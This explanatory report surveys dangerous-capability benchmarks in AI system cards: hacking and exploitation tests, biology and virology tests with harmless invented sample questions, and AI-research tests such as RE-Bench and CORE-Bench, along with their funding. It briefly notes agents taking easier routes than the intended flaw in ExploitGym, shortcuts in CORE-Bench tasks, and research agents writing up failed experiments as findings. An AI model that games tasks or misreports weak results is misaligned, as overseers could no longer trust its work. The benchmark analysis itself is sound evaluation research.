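Opus 4.6 therefore seems to have been the first model to solve every task that Anthropic ran. Mythos Preview may have been the first to do so without any failures. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks on each model, so its results don't show that any model solved all 40.

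### Why Anthropic stopped relying on it

Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview card, as quoted in the newsletter kenhuangus, that Cybench is "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". AI World reports that Anthropic had already called the benchmark saturated in the Opus 4.6 card.

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both had perfect Cybench scores, so the benchmark could not distinguish their capabilities. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the general public but withheld Mythos Preview from general release, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. The card included the Cybench score, but the evidence behind the decision to restrict access came from elsewhere.

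Cybench, published in August 2024, lasted about 18 months if counted to the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or 20 months if counted to the Mythos Preview card. It was useful as a rule-out test for less time, because Opus 4.5 had already reached 89% by late 2025.

The wide range of difficulty kept the benchmark useful for less time than one might expect. A task that takes nearly 25 hours is only about seven doublings longer than an 11-minute one. If Opus 4.6 solved the hardest task (which may have been among the five that Anthropic left out), the longest task within a model's reach doubled roughly every two and a half months. This estimate is crude, given the different agents and possible memorisation, but it suggests that a team would have to make its hardest tasks far harder to keep a benchmark useful for even one more year.

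### CyberGym

The Mythos Preview card also includes a harder benchmark, CyberGym, from a team at the University of California, Berkeley. Instead of competition puzzles, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in 188 real software projects. The agent gets a short description of a flaw and the source code from before the fix. It must write an input that triggers the flaw, which usually crashes the program.

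Scoring is automatic. The input must crash the old version of the program but not the repaired one, which is meant to show that it triggered the flaw in question and not some other bug.

Wang, Shi and colleagues also collected evidence that these scores track real-world ability. They had two OpenAI models look for unknown flaws in current software, and confirmed 7 flaws found by GPT-4.1 and 22 found by GPT-5. GPT-5 had also done better on the benchmark when allowed to reason at length. Two models are a small sample, but the Cybench paper has no comparable check.

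GPT-5 had the best score in the paper, 22.0% on a 300-task subset. CyberGym spread quickly, and its creators list Claude, Kimi and GLM (the last two from Chinese developers) among the model families whose system cards use it. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6, according to R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), which takes the figures from Anthropic's card. Epoch AI later used 74% for Opus 4.6, following a note in the Opus 4.7 card. That figure would narrow the gap from 16 points to 9.

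Epoch AI also considers CyberGym essentially saturated, although nobody has scored 100%. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. The instructions also don't make clear that the agent must trigger that particular flaw. Anthropic found that frontier models produce some crash at least 95% of the time, so many of the remaining failures may come from agents that found a different bug. By Epoch AI's assessment, CyberGym took about a year to saturate, less time than the benchmark it was supposed to replace.

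### ExploitGym and ExploitBench

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 test exploitation, which goes well beyond making a program crash to taking control of it.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has two hours to turn these into an attack that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a flag. The 898 tasks cover ordinary applications, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A second AI agent checks that the attack used the intended flaw, because models often found an easier method.

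Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on only 15, even though Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 tied on Cybench. Mythos Preview's score was 17.5%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's initial Cybench score in 2024. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that probably only 60–70% of the flaws allow a full attack, so models have less room to improve than that score suggests.

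The headline scores also come from tests on software with standard defences switched off. When the researchers turned the defences on and repeated Mythos Preview's 157 successful attacks, 45 succeeded. The headline scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an attack would work against a well-protected machine.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses only 41 flaws, all in V8, and leaves the engine's defences on. It also gives the agent the official fix, which shows where the flaw is. The agent earns credit for up to 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own, instead of a single pass or fail. This is a more thorough version of the idea behind Cybench's subtasks, with the advantage that the agent must demonstrate each step to an automatic checker instead of answering a question about it.

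Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. None of the eight publicly available models did this with any flaw in the main test, although GPT-5.5 did with one when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. Lee and Brumley limited agents to 300 turns instead of a fixed number of hours, because a time limit penalises models that run on slow servers.

Epoch AI relies on ExploitBench and ExploitGym to separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5, two models that had looked similar on older tests. ExploitBench is narrow because it covers a small number of flaws in a single target, while ExploitGym is broader but depends on an AI judge. Mythos Preview is ahead on both, which is more convincing than either result alone.

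### Who paid for the replacements

| Benchmark | Published | Tasks | Mythos Preview's score | Disclosed outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | August 2024 | 40 | 100% (35 tasks run) | Open Philanthropy |
| CyberGym | June 2025 | 1,507 | 83% | US National Science Foundation, in part |
| ExploitGym | May 2026 | 898 | 17.5% | Model access and staff help from developers |
| ExploitBench | May 2026 | 41 | 44% (ran its own code) | API credits from Anthropic |

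The CyberGym paper acknowledges partial funding from the US National Science Foundation. Dawn Song, one of the benchmark's creators, also leads a cyberoffence project at Berkeley funded by an Open Philanthropy grant. That grant began in June 2025, the same month the paper appeared, so it is very unlikely to have paid for the original benchmark.

The grant could have helped with later work. Song also co-authored ExploitGym and a CyberGym sequel, *CyberGym-E2E*. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 real flaws to test whether agents can find, trigger and repair a flaw. Both projects came out during the grant, and ExploitGym covers a later stage of an attack, in line with the grant's aim. However, the ExploitGym paper names no funder, and the link to the grant remains a guess for both projects.

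AI developers were more closely involved in ExploitGym than a funder would normally be. Its co-authors include staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The academic authors developed the design and methods, while the companies gave feedback, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments. Anthropic helped produce the results for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so its staff contributed to the comparison that makes its newest model look most impressive.

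Anthropic supplied API credits for testing its models on ExploitBench, but Lee and Brumley report that the company had no part in the measurements or their interpretation. They still needed Anthropic's agreement to test Mythos Preview, because the model wasn't public. A grant can pay for building a benchmark and running it on public models, but testing a withheld model requires the developer's permission.

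## Biology benchmarks in developers' reports

Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology benchmarks overlap much more than their hacking benchmarks, which are mostly different. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that in spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published results from LAB-Bench, which Open Philanthropy funded, and from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). However, the companies ran these tests differently, so their scores can rarely be compared safely.

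Biology is also harder to test automatically. A short program can confirm that an agent found the flag in a hacking exercise, but it can't confirm that an experiment would have worked. The main biology benchmarks therefore consist of questions about laboratory work and don't require the model to do any.

### LAB-Bench and ProtocolQA

FutureHouse published LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, in July 2024. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques 2024) thanks Open Philanthropy for support that "made this work possible", which is consistent with the March 2024 grant. It also thanks Eric and Wendy Schmidt for supporting FutureHouse's research, so Open Philanthropy may not have funded all of the work on the benchmark.

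The 2,457 questions cover skills that biologists use in research. The model has to find facts in scientific papers (LitQA2), databases (DbQA) and supplementary files (SuppQA), read figures (FigQA) and tables (TableQA), and work with DNA and other sequences (SeqQA). The 41 Cloning Scenarios are multi-step questions that Rodriques expected to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes each.

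The remaining category, ProtocolQA, matters most for safety testing. Its creators took published laboratory protocols and changed or removed a step. Each question describes the disappointing result and asks how to fix the procedure. An invented, harmless example might go like this:

> A student pours a plain gel, loads her DNA samples and runs the current. She sees nothing under ultraviolet light. What should she change?
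> (a) Run the current longer. (b) Add a stain that binds to DNA. (c) Pour a larger gel. (d) Chill the samples first.

The answer is (b), because the protocol left out the stain.

FutureHouse made every question multiple choice because Rodriques did not trust automatic marking of open answers in most categories. He acknowledged that models can score above chance on multiple-choice questions by eliminating unlikely options. On the Cloning Scenarios, some models scored above chance by declining the hard questions and guessing at the easier ones.

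When the benchmark launched, models did much worse than humans in every category except TableQA, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly ahead on precision. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, since they had no tools and the humans could use any tool except an AI chatbot. But many human testers thought the Cloning Scenarios weren't worth the effort, so the human score there may be too low.

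FutureHouse built the benchmark to measure progress towards automating science. Rodriques considered human-level scores across it necessary but not sufficient for a valuable research assistant. Developers have since reported results on the same questions in the dangerous-capability chapters of their reports, presumably because a model that can fix an ordinary protocol might also fix a dangerous one.

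### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the VCT in April 2025. It tests whether a model can help with practical problems in virology experiments, including the kind of know-how that laboratory workers usually learn from each other. Many questions include an image. A harmless question in the same style, again invented, would be:

> A researcher stains cells with a green dye. In her photograph the whole field glows green, including the gaps between cells. Which of these could explain it?
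> (a) She didn't wash off the excess dye. (b) She used too little dye. (c) The camera's exposure was too long. (d) She labelled the slide wrongly.

SecureBio recommends a multiple-response format, in which the model must pick every right answer and no wrong ones. If (a) and (c) are both right, choosing only (a) scores zero. With four options there are 15 possible non-empty sets of answers, so a random guess succeeds about 7% of the time, compared with 25% for a question with one right answer.

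The strict scoring helps explain experts' low scores. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2, gives a median expert score of 22.1% for a closely related set of SecureBio virology questions, so a model can beat the median expert and still get most of the questions wrong.

The VCT's funder remains unconfirmed, so it would be a mistake to count the test as a success for any particular grant programme.

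### WMDP and BioLP-bench

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests factual knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions, each with four options and one right answer. A far milder question of this type would be "Which disease did vaccination eradicate by 1980?", with smallpox, measles, polio and anthrax as the options.

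Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would help people build one, so the team wrote questions about related topics instead. They removed 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish, and later used them to check the public ones. Two models scored about equally well on both sets, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

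Li and colleagues intended WMDP partly as a rule-out test, since a model that knows the facts may still be unable to combine them into a workable plan. But even when it came out, WMDP was of little use for ruling out risk from capable models, because Yi-34B, an openly available model, already scored 76.3% on the biology questions in the original paper.

WMDP's other purpose was to help researchers develop "unlearning", which means removing selected knowledge from a trained model. The benchmark can serve this purpose even when models start with high scores. The team's method cut Yi-34B's biology score to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while lowering its score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU only from 72.9% to 69.0%. It also removed a good deal of harmless knowledge of introductory virology.

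WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop. Its acknowledgements list a doctoral fellowship for one author and support from a training programme for two others, but no funder for the whole project. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI each had several staff on the team and may have paid for much of the project themselves.

BioLP-bench, which Ivanov published in 2024, is closer to ProtocolQA. The model reads a laboratory protocol containing a mistake that would ruin the experiment and harmless changes it should ignore. For instance, a protocol for growing baker's yeast might specify a different flask and say to mix the yeast into water at 95°C. A good answer would point out that the water would kill the yeast, without objecting to the flask. The model has to write its answer, and another model marks it. The funding for BioLP-bench is also unconfirmed, so LAB-Bench is the only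 one of the four with a clear link to a philanthropic grant for the benchmark itself.

### Who reports what

The table shows which of these tests appear in seven model reports from 2025 and 2026. "No" means the developer did not report the test, and a question mark means its use is unconfirmed.

| Model | Developer | LAB-Bench | Virology test | WMDP (biology and chemistry) | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
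| o3 (April 2025) | OpenAI | ProtocolQA, open-ended | Yes, single answer | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic | ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios, SeqQA, FigQA | Yes, multiple response | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Google DeepMind | ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios, SeqQA | Yes, single answer | Yes | No |
| Grok-4.1 Thinking | xAI | ? | ? | ? | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | OpenAI | ProtocolQA, open-ended | Yes, 350 private questions | No | No |
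| Code World Model (May 2026) | Meta | ProtocolQA, SeqQA, LitQA2 | Yes, text only | Yes | Yes |
| Beam (2026) | Reflection AI | ? | Yes, text only | ? | ? |

Reed and colleagues list the tests for the three models from spring 2025. The Code World Model entries come from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), and the Beam entry from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The evidence for Grok is weaker. The *BioLP-Bench* page on LLM Stats, a leaderboard website, lists a score of 37% that xAI reported itself.

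Developers report ProtocolQA and the virology test most often. Every developer confirmed to have used LAB-Bench reports ProtocolQA. Most of LAB-Bench's other categories appear much less often, and DbQA, SuppQA and TableQA don't appear at all. Government testers also used LAB-Bench.

Meta is the only developer in the table confirmed to report all four tests. It wanted to show that openly releasing Code World Model, a fairly small coding model, would add little risk, so it compared the model with three capable models that anyone could already download. An old benchmark can support this comparison more easily than it can show that a frontier model is not dangerous, because it can still show that one model is weaker than another when both score too high to rule out danger. On WMDP's biology questions, for example, Code World Model scored 78.1% and the other three scored between 83.2% and 86.4%.

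### LAB-Bench as a question-answering test

LAB-Bench is entirely multiple-choice, so it seems an odd fit for Open Philanthropy's 2023 call, which was for agent tasks and excluded ordinary question-and-answer tests.

The best defence of LAB-Bench's multiple-choice format is Rodriques's point that many tasks in LitQA2, DbQA, SuppQA and SeqQA require tools. An agent might have to search the literature, query a database or run a program to find the right option. When a model has these tools, LAB-Bench tests it as an agent, and the multiple-choice format is just a convenient way to grade its answers.

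But FutureHouse didn't give models tools in its own first tests, and developers have mostly favoured ProtocolQA, the part of the benchmark that needs them least. Its questions can be answered without tools. Meta ran LitQA2 and SeqQA with and without tools, and ProtocolQA as plain multiple choice. For LitQA2, the tool was a search system that Meta had loaded with every paper the questions drew on. The system raised scores dramatically, but the models didn't have to find those papers among millions of others.

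On the whole, developers have used LAB-Bench as roughly the type of test that the call was meant to exclude. It still has some use for safety, because a model that can't find the errors in a written protocol is unlikely to be much help when an experiment fails. But Open Philanthropy had hoped to measure what agents could do in realistic settings, and ProtocolQA scores are only indirect evidence of this.

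FutureHouse's successor benchmark, LABBench2, moves away from multiple choice. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing models with real scientific requests, it uses free-response tasks in more realistic contexts.

### How developers changed the tests

OpenAI had already made a similar change to ProtocolQA. It removed the answer options from 108 of the questions and considered this version harder and more realistic. In the gel example above, the model would have to name the missing stain instead of choosing it from a list.

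The people behind FutureHouse's human score had seen the answer options, so the score was no longer a useful comparison once the options were removed. OpenAI therefore recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience to answer the new version. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus score was 54%. All the models in the GPT-5.2 card scored below both.

This is a careful way to modify a benchmark, and Reed and colleagues praise OpenAI for clearly explaining the change in its earlier o3 report. The change still prevents comparison with other companies' results. Meta used 82 ProtocolQA questions and kept the multiple-choice format, so both its question set and its format differ from OpenAI's.

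Changes to the virology test caused a worse problem. OpenAI tested o3 on an early version of the VCT in which the model chose a single answer. o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both models in its multiple-response format, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have saturated at about 59%.

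The format also affects comparisons with humans. SecureBio's experts took the harder multiple-response version, so their median score of 22.1% is too low a baseline for a model that only has to choose one answer. OpenAI reports that every model in the GPT-5.2 card beat this median, and describes the test as multiple choice. If OpenAI still used the single-answer format, a model could have beaten the experts by guessing among four options.

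Other developers removed the questions with images. Meta tested text-only models on 101 questions, and Reflection AI kept 107 of 279. The expert scores they quote, 22.0% and 21.1%, are close to OpenAI's figure, so removing these questions doesn't seem to have made the test much easier for humans. But the scores don't measure whether a model can examine a photograph of a failed experiment, which a novice may well want help with.

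Small subsets also give imprecise scores. Code World Model scored 23.8% on the VCT, with a margin of error of about 6 points. That is roughly the expert level, though the model could plausibly be somewhat above or below it. It would not have met the common standard for clearing a model, which is doing much worse than experts. Meta still counted the result as reassuring because the three existing models scored between 25.7% and 40.7%. Two companies could therefore draw different conclusions from the same score on the same questions, depending on whether they compare the model with experts or with other models.

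OpenAI's biology results were mixed by the end of 2025, with GPT-5.2 scoring above the expert baseline on virology and below it on open-ended ProtocolQA. OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to the model, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It also applied them to its next general-purpose reasoning model in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

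### How much the reports disclose

Readers can account for changes to a test only if developers describe them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, lists 28 things a model report should disclose about a chemical or biological benchmark. They fall into six groups: the threat the test is relevant to, how the test works, how the testers got the model's best effort, the model's results, a human or other baseline, and the conclusions.

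Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with this standard. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report independently, and then all three settled disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Some of the criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so the comparison uses a total of 23.

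For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully or partly met the criterion on at least one test. No single report came close to that total. OpenAI fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its version of ProtocolQA, and Anthropic met 11 of 23 for LAB-Bench. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

Developers often omitted different information. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to beat experts on three of six tests and to be plausibly level on the other three. The original report showed only that it did better than earlier Gemini models. The virology comparison again overstated the model's performance relative to experts, because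 the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. None included a sample question, full details of how testers tried to get the model's best performance, or a statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a sample question could contain dangerous information and prompting methods could be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues suggest redacting the sensitive parts, or giving the details to an independent third party who can vouch for them.

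All three researchers also helped write the standard, so they were checking the companies' reports against advice they considered important. The reports came out before the standard, so the companies couldn't have followed it deliberately. The sample probably makes the industry's reporting look better than it was, because the researchers chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Some other companies had published too little about their biology tests to compare, or had published no report at all for their flagship models.

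### Do high scores mean real help in the laboratory?

Even a fully documented score may be a poor guide to danger. Critics object that answering questions about experiments is very different from helping an untrained person carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this objection. The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial.

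The trial randomly split 153 participants with little laboratory experience into 77 who could use AI models and the internet and 76 who could use only the internet. They worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. Their tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used materials chosen so that nobody made anything dangerous.

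The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group did, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is far from statistically significant.

The models' benchmark scores suggested that participants would do better than they did. Participants had access to the same families of models as in the STREAM comparison, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with safety classifiers switched off. Hong and colleagues chose the models based on their scores on ProtocolQA, the VCT and cloning questions. On the VCT, o3 scored 44%, twice the expert median, but access to it and the other models did not make novices competent at virology.

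Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. The participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs of their work might have helped the models diagnose problems. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because some laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching.

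The models also made mistakes that the benchmarks should in principle have predicted. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

The trial is weaker evidence against a benefit from AI assistance than its headline figures suggest. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because only nine people finished, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Many more people completed the cell culture task, 68.8% of those with AI and 55.3% of those without, though this difference also narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

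In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a substantial benefit. This is evidence against an enormous effect from these models, but the effect could still be large enough to matter.

The objection therefore applies to treating a high score as proof that a model gives novices dangerous abilities. It is weaker against rule-out tests, because all the main models in the trial had high scores, so the trial couldn't show whether a low score means little danger. Everyone in the AI group also had the same choice of models, so the trial doesn't show whether a better VCT score leads to more help in the laboratory.

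The trial also does not show how much help late-2026 models would give. The participants used mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A new trial could test the benchmark directly by giving one group a model with a low VCT score and another group a model with a high one. With completion rates near 6%, though, it would need far more than 153 people, or easier tasks.

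## AI research benchmarks: funded tests beside developers' own

Developers share more tests in biology than in any other area. In AI research, OpenAI and Anthropic rely mainly on tests they built themselves, and no known system card uses a benchmark funded by Open Philanthropy's AI research grants.

Several safety frameworks include a capability threshold for AI research. A model that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors, leaving less time to test each one and build safeguards for it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High capability in AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against a 2024 baseline. One sign of Critical capability is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

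### From single tasks to the pace of research

These definitions concern how fast a whole company makes progress, while a benchmark measures success on separate tasks. Suppose agents take over a share *f* of a project and do it *s* times as fast as people. If the steps have to happen one after another, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

If agents do 80% of the work ten times as fast, the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if they do their share instantly, the project can't go more than five times as fast, because people still have to do the other 20%. A test therefore has to cover the parts of research that are hardest for agents, since those parts limit the project's overall speed.

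Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that most existing tests leave out choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising when to start again. In a typical test, the agent tries to improve a predefined measure, such as the speed of a training program, and another program checks the result. The omitted parts of research are much harder to score automatically.

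### RE-Bench and time horizons

METR published RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark), a set of seven automatically scored machine-learning tasks, in November 2024. In one task, the agent has to speed up a program for fine-tuning a language model as much as possible without changing what the program does. In another, it has to predict the best size and training length for a model, using only experiments that each take less than a fiftieth of that model's computing budget.

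METR gave human experts eight hours per task and told them to get the best score they could. An agent matches the experts on a task if it reaches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. The experts could use AI tools, so this standard may be somewhat higher than people could reach without them.

RE-Bench also feeds into METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, combined its seven tasks with 97 longer software tasks and 66 very short ones. They estimated how long each task takes a skilled person and fitted a curve to each model's results:

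P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, the formula simplifies to *h* / (*h* + *t*), so a model with a one-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. In the data, the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a one-hour horizon can't reliably do tasks that take a human an hour.

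Kwa and colleagues found that AI models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at at least 16 hours, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The measure also depends heavily on whose working time is used for comparison. When Kwa and colleagues tried five issues from one of METR's own code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents' results were more consistent with the contractors' times. A model with an eight-hour horizon may therefore save an experienced employee much less than eight hours, which is a problem if the threshold concerns help for a company's own researchers.

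METR received none of the 22 grants from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call, and Kwa and colleagues name no funder. In October 2024, METR announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors. RE-Bench came out a month later, so most of the work on it must have preceded that funding.

Developers have reported both measures. Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) gives results on five of the RE-Bench tasks, leaving out two that need internet access. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a time-horizon estimate by METR. Developers have taken up these measures more visibly than any of the AI research benchmarks from the 2023 call.

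### What came of the Princeton grant

Open Philanthropy gave Princeton $863,143 for an AI R&D benchmark led by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. His group is known for CORE-Bench, but that does not by itself show that the grant paid for it.

The evidence that Open Philanthropy funded *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is weak. The paper acknowledges Princeton and computing support from OpenAI, but not Open Philanthropy. *CORE-Bench* also fits the category of AI research benchmarks only loosely. An agent has to rerun the code behind a published paper and report a result, such as a model's accuracy on its test data. Reproducing a study is a useful skill for an AI researcher, but most AI research involves other work, and the 90 papers come from medicine and social science as well as computer science.

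Later papers from the group do acknowledge the funder under its new name, Coefficient Giving. They include *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which is a follow-up to CORE-Bench; *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026); and the study by Kirgis and colleagues. All three also acknowledge other funders, and none identifies a particular grant in its acknowledgements. The Kirgis study fits the grant's subject best, but that fit and the acknowledgement are the only evidence linking it to the grant.

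CORE-Bench soon stopped being useful as a measure of accuracy. In 2024 the best agent solved 21% of tasks at the hardest level. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version. Scores also depended heavily on the agent software. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex CLI, but only 51% with the software the Princeton team had built for the benchmark.

No known system card reports CORE-Bench results, though outside researchers have run the benchmark on models from several developers, as in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025).

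Nadgir and colleagues also measured how much an AI agent speeds people up, which is closer to what the thresholds describe. Five evaluators tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. The sessions without AI lasted about 2.1 times as long, and this probably understates the gap, because a fifth of them hit the three-hour limit. However, the evaluators were co-authors of the study, and reproducing a result is only one step in a research project.

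### Testing open-ended research

In what they call a "shadow evaluation", Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two machine-learning papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credits for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

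The agents did all of the engineering, renting and repairing machines and running hundreds of experiments with very little help. But the graders clearly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, dropped them after small, weak experiments, and wrote up the failures as findings. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of trying a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

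A study of two papers can't settle much. The graders knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some of the project's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

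The results suggest that a model could do very well on RE-Bench and still be a poor independent researcher, but they don't show that such a model is below the threshold for AI research. Kirgis and colleagues accept that companies may greatly speed up AI development without automating open-ended research, for instance if most progress comes from improving well-defined measures.

### The Algorithmic Research Group's benchmark

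The Algorithmic Research Group's $1,052,500 grant is larger than Princeton's, but there is less evidence of uptake. The group published *ML Research Benchmark* in October 2024 and thanked Open Philanthropy. The benchmark consists of seven tasks from competitions at machine-learning conferences, such as training a model on limited data or compressing one. The two agents tested could follow complex instructions and produce basic results, but they struggled to improve those results through further research.

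The award came only two months before the paper, so Open Philanthropy's earlier support for the group probably paid for most of the work. The output of the larger grant is unconfirmed. No known system card uses *ML Research Benchmark*. RE-Bench, a competing benchmark published a month later, had the same number of tasks and included a comparison with human experts.

The Boston University grant has a more likely match in RExBench, which tests whether coding agents can extend existing AI research. Both of the project's leaders helped create the benchmark.

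### Tests from inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have put more weight on their own tests. The table gives examples from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card and Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.

| Test | Developer | What the model has to do | Can outsiders run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI PRs | OpenAI | Reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees made | No |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | OpenAI | Diagnose 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day | No |
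| SWE-Lancer | OpenAI | Complete paid freelance software jobs | Partly |
| MLE-Bench | OpenAI | Compete in 75 past data-science competitions | Yes |
| Speed-up tasks | Anthropic | Make AI research code run faster, for example code that trains a small language model | No |

"PR" stands for pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. OpenAI gives the model the code as it was before an employee's change and a description of what is needed, then runs hidden tests on the model's version. SWE-Lancer uses similar material from outside the company, with roughly 1,400 jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, for which clients had paid more than $1 million in total.

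In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also described its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's actual AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. By this measure, Claude's share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

The first advantage of in-house tests is realism. OpenAI's threshold is about helping its researchers, and a sample of their past work is more direct evidence of that than a set of competition tasks. The sample also includes the messy, unfamiliar code that slowed METR's contractors down so much.

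Keeping a test private also helps because models can't find the answers on the web, although the developer still has to keep them out of its own training data. Most companies also couldn't publish such a test without revealing their code and research plans. By contrast, CORE-Bench is public, and Nadgir and colleagues found that 20 of its 45 hardest-level tasks had shortcuts that could let an agent get the answer without properly reproducing the paper.

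In-house tests can stay difficult for longer than grant-funded ones. Employees write new code every day, so a company can easily replace old tasks with harder ones, while a grant-funded team usually has to publish a fixed set. Scores on speed-up tasks can also keep rising until the code can't run any faster.

### What outsiders lose

The main drawback of a private test is that nobody outside the company can check it. Besides the shortcuts, Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the hardest CORE-Bench tasks, including wrong answers in the key and tasks that were impossible to solve. Many of these errors appeared only once agents were good enough to reach them. The researcher Nicholas Carlini found some of the grading errors when he ran his own agent on the public tasks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's private tests may well contain similar mistakes, but outsiders could not find them.

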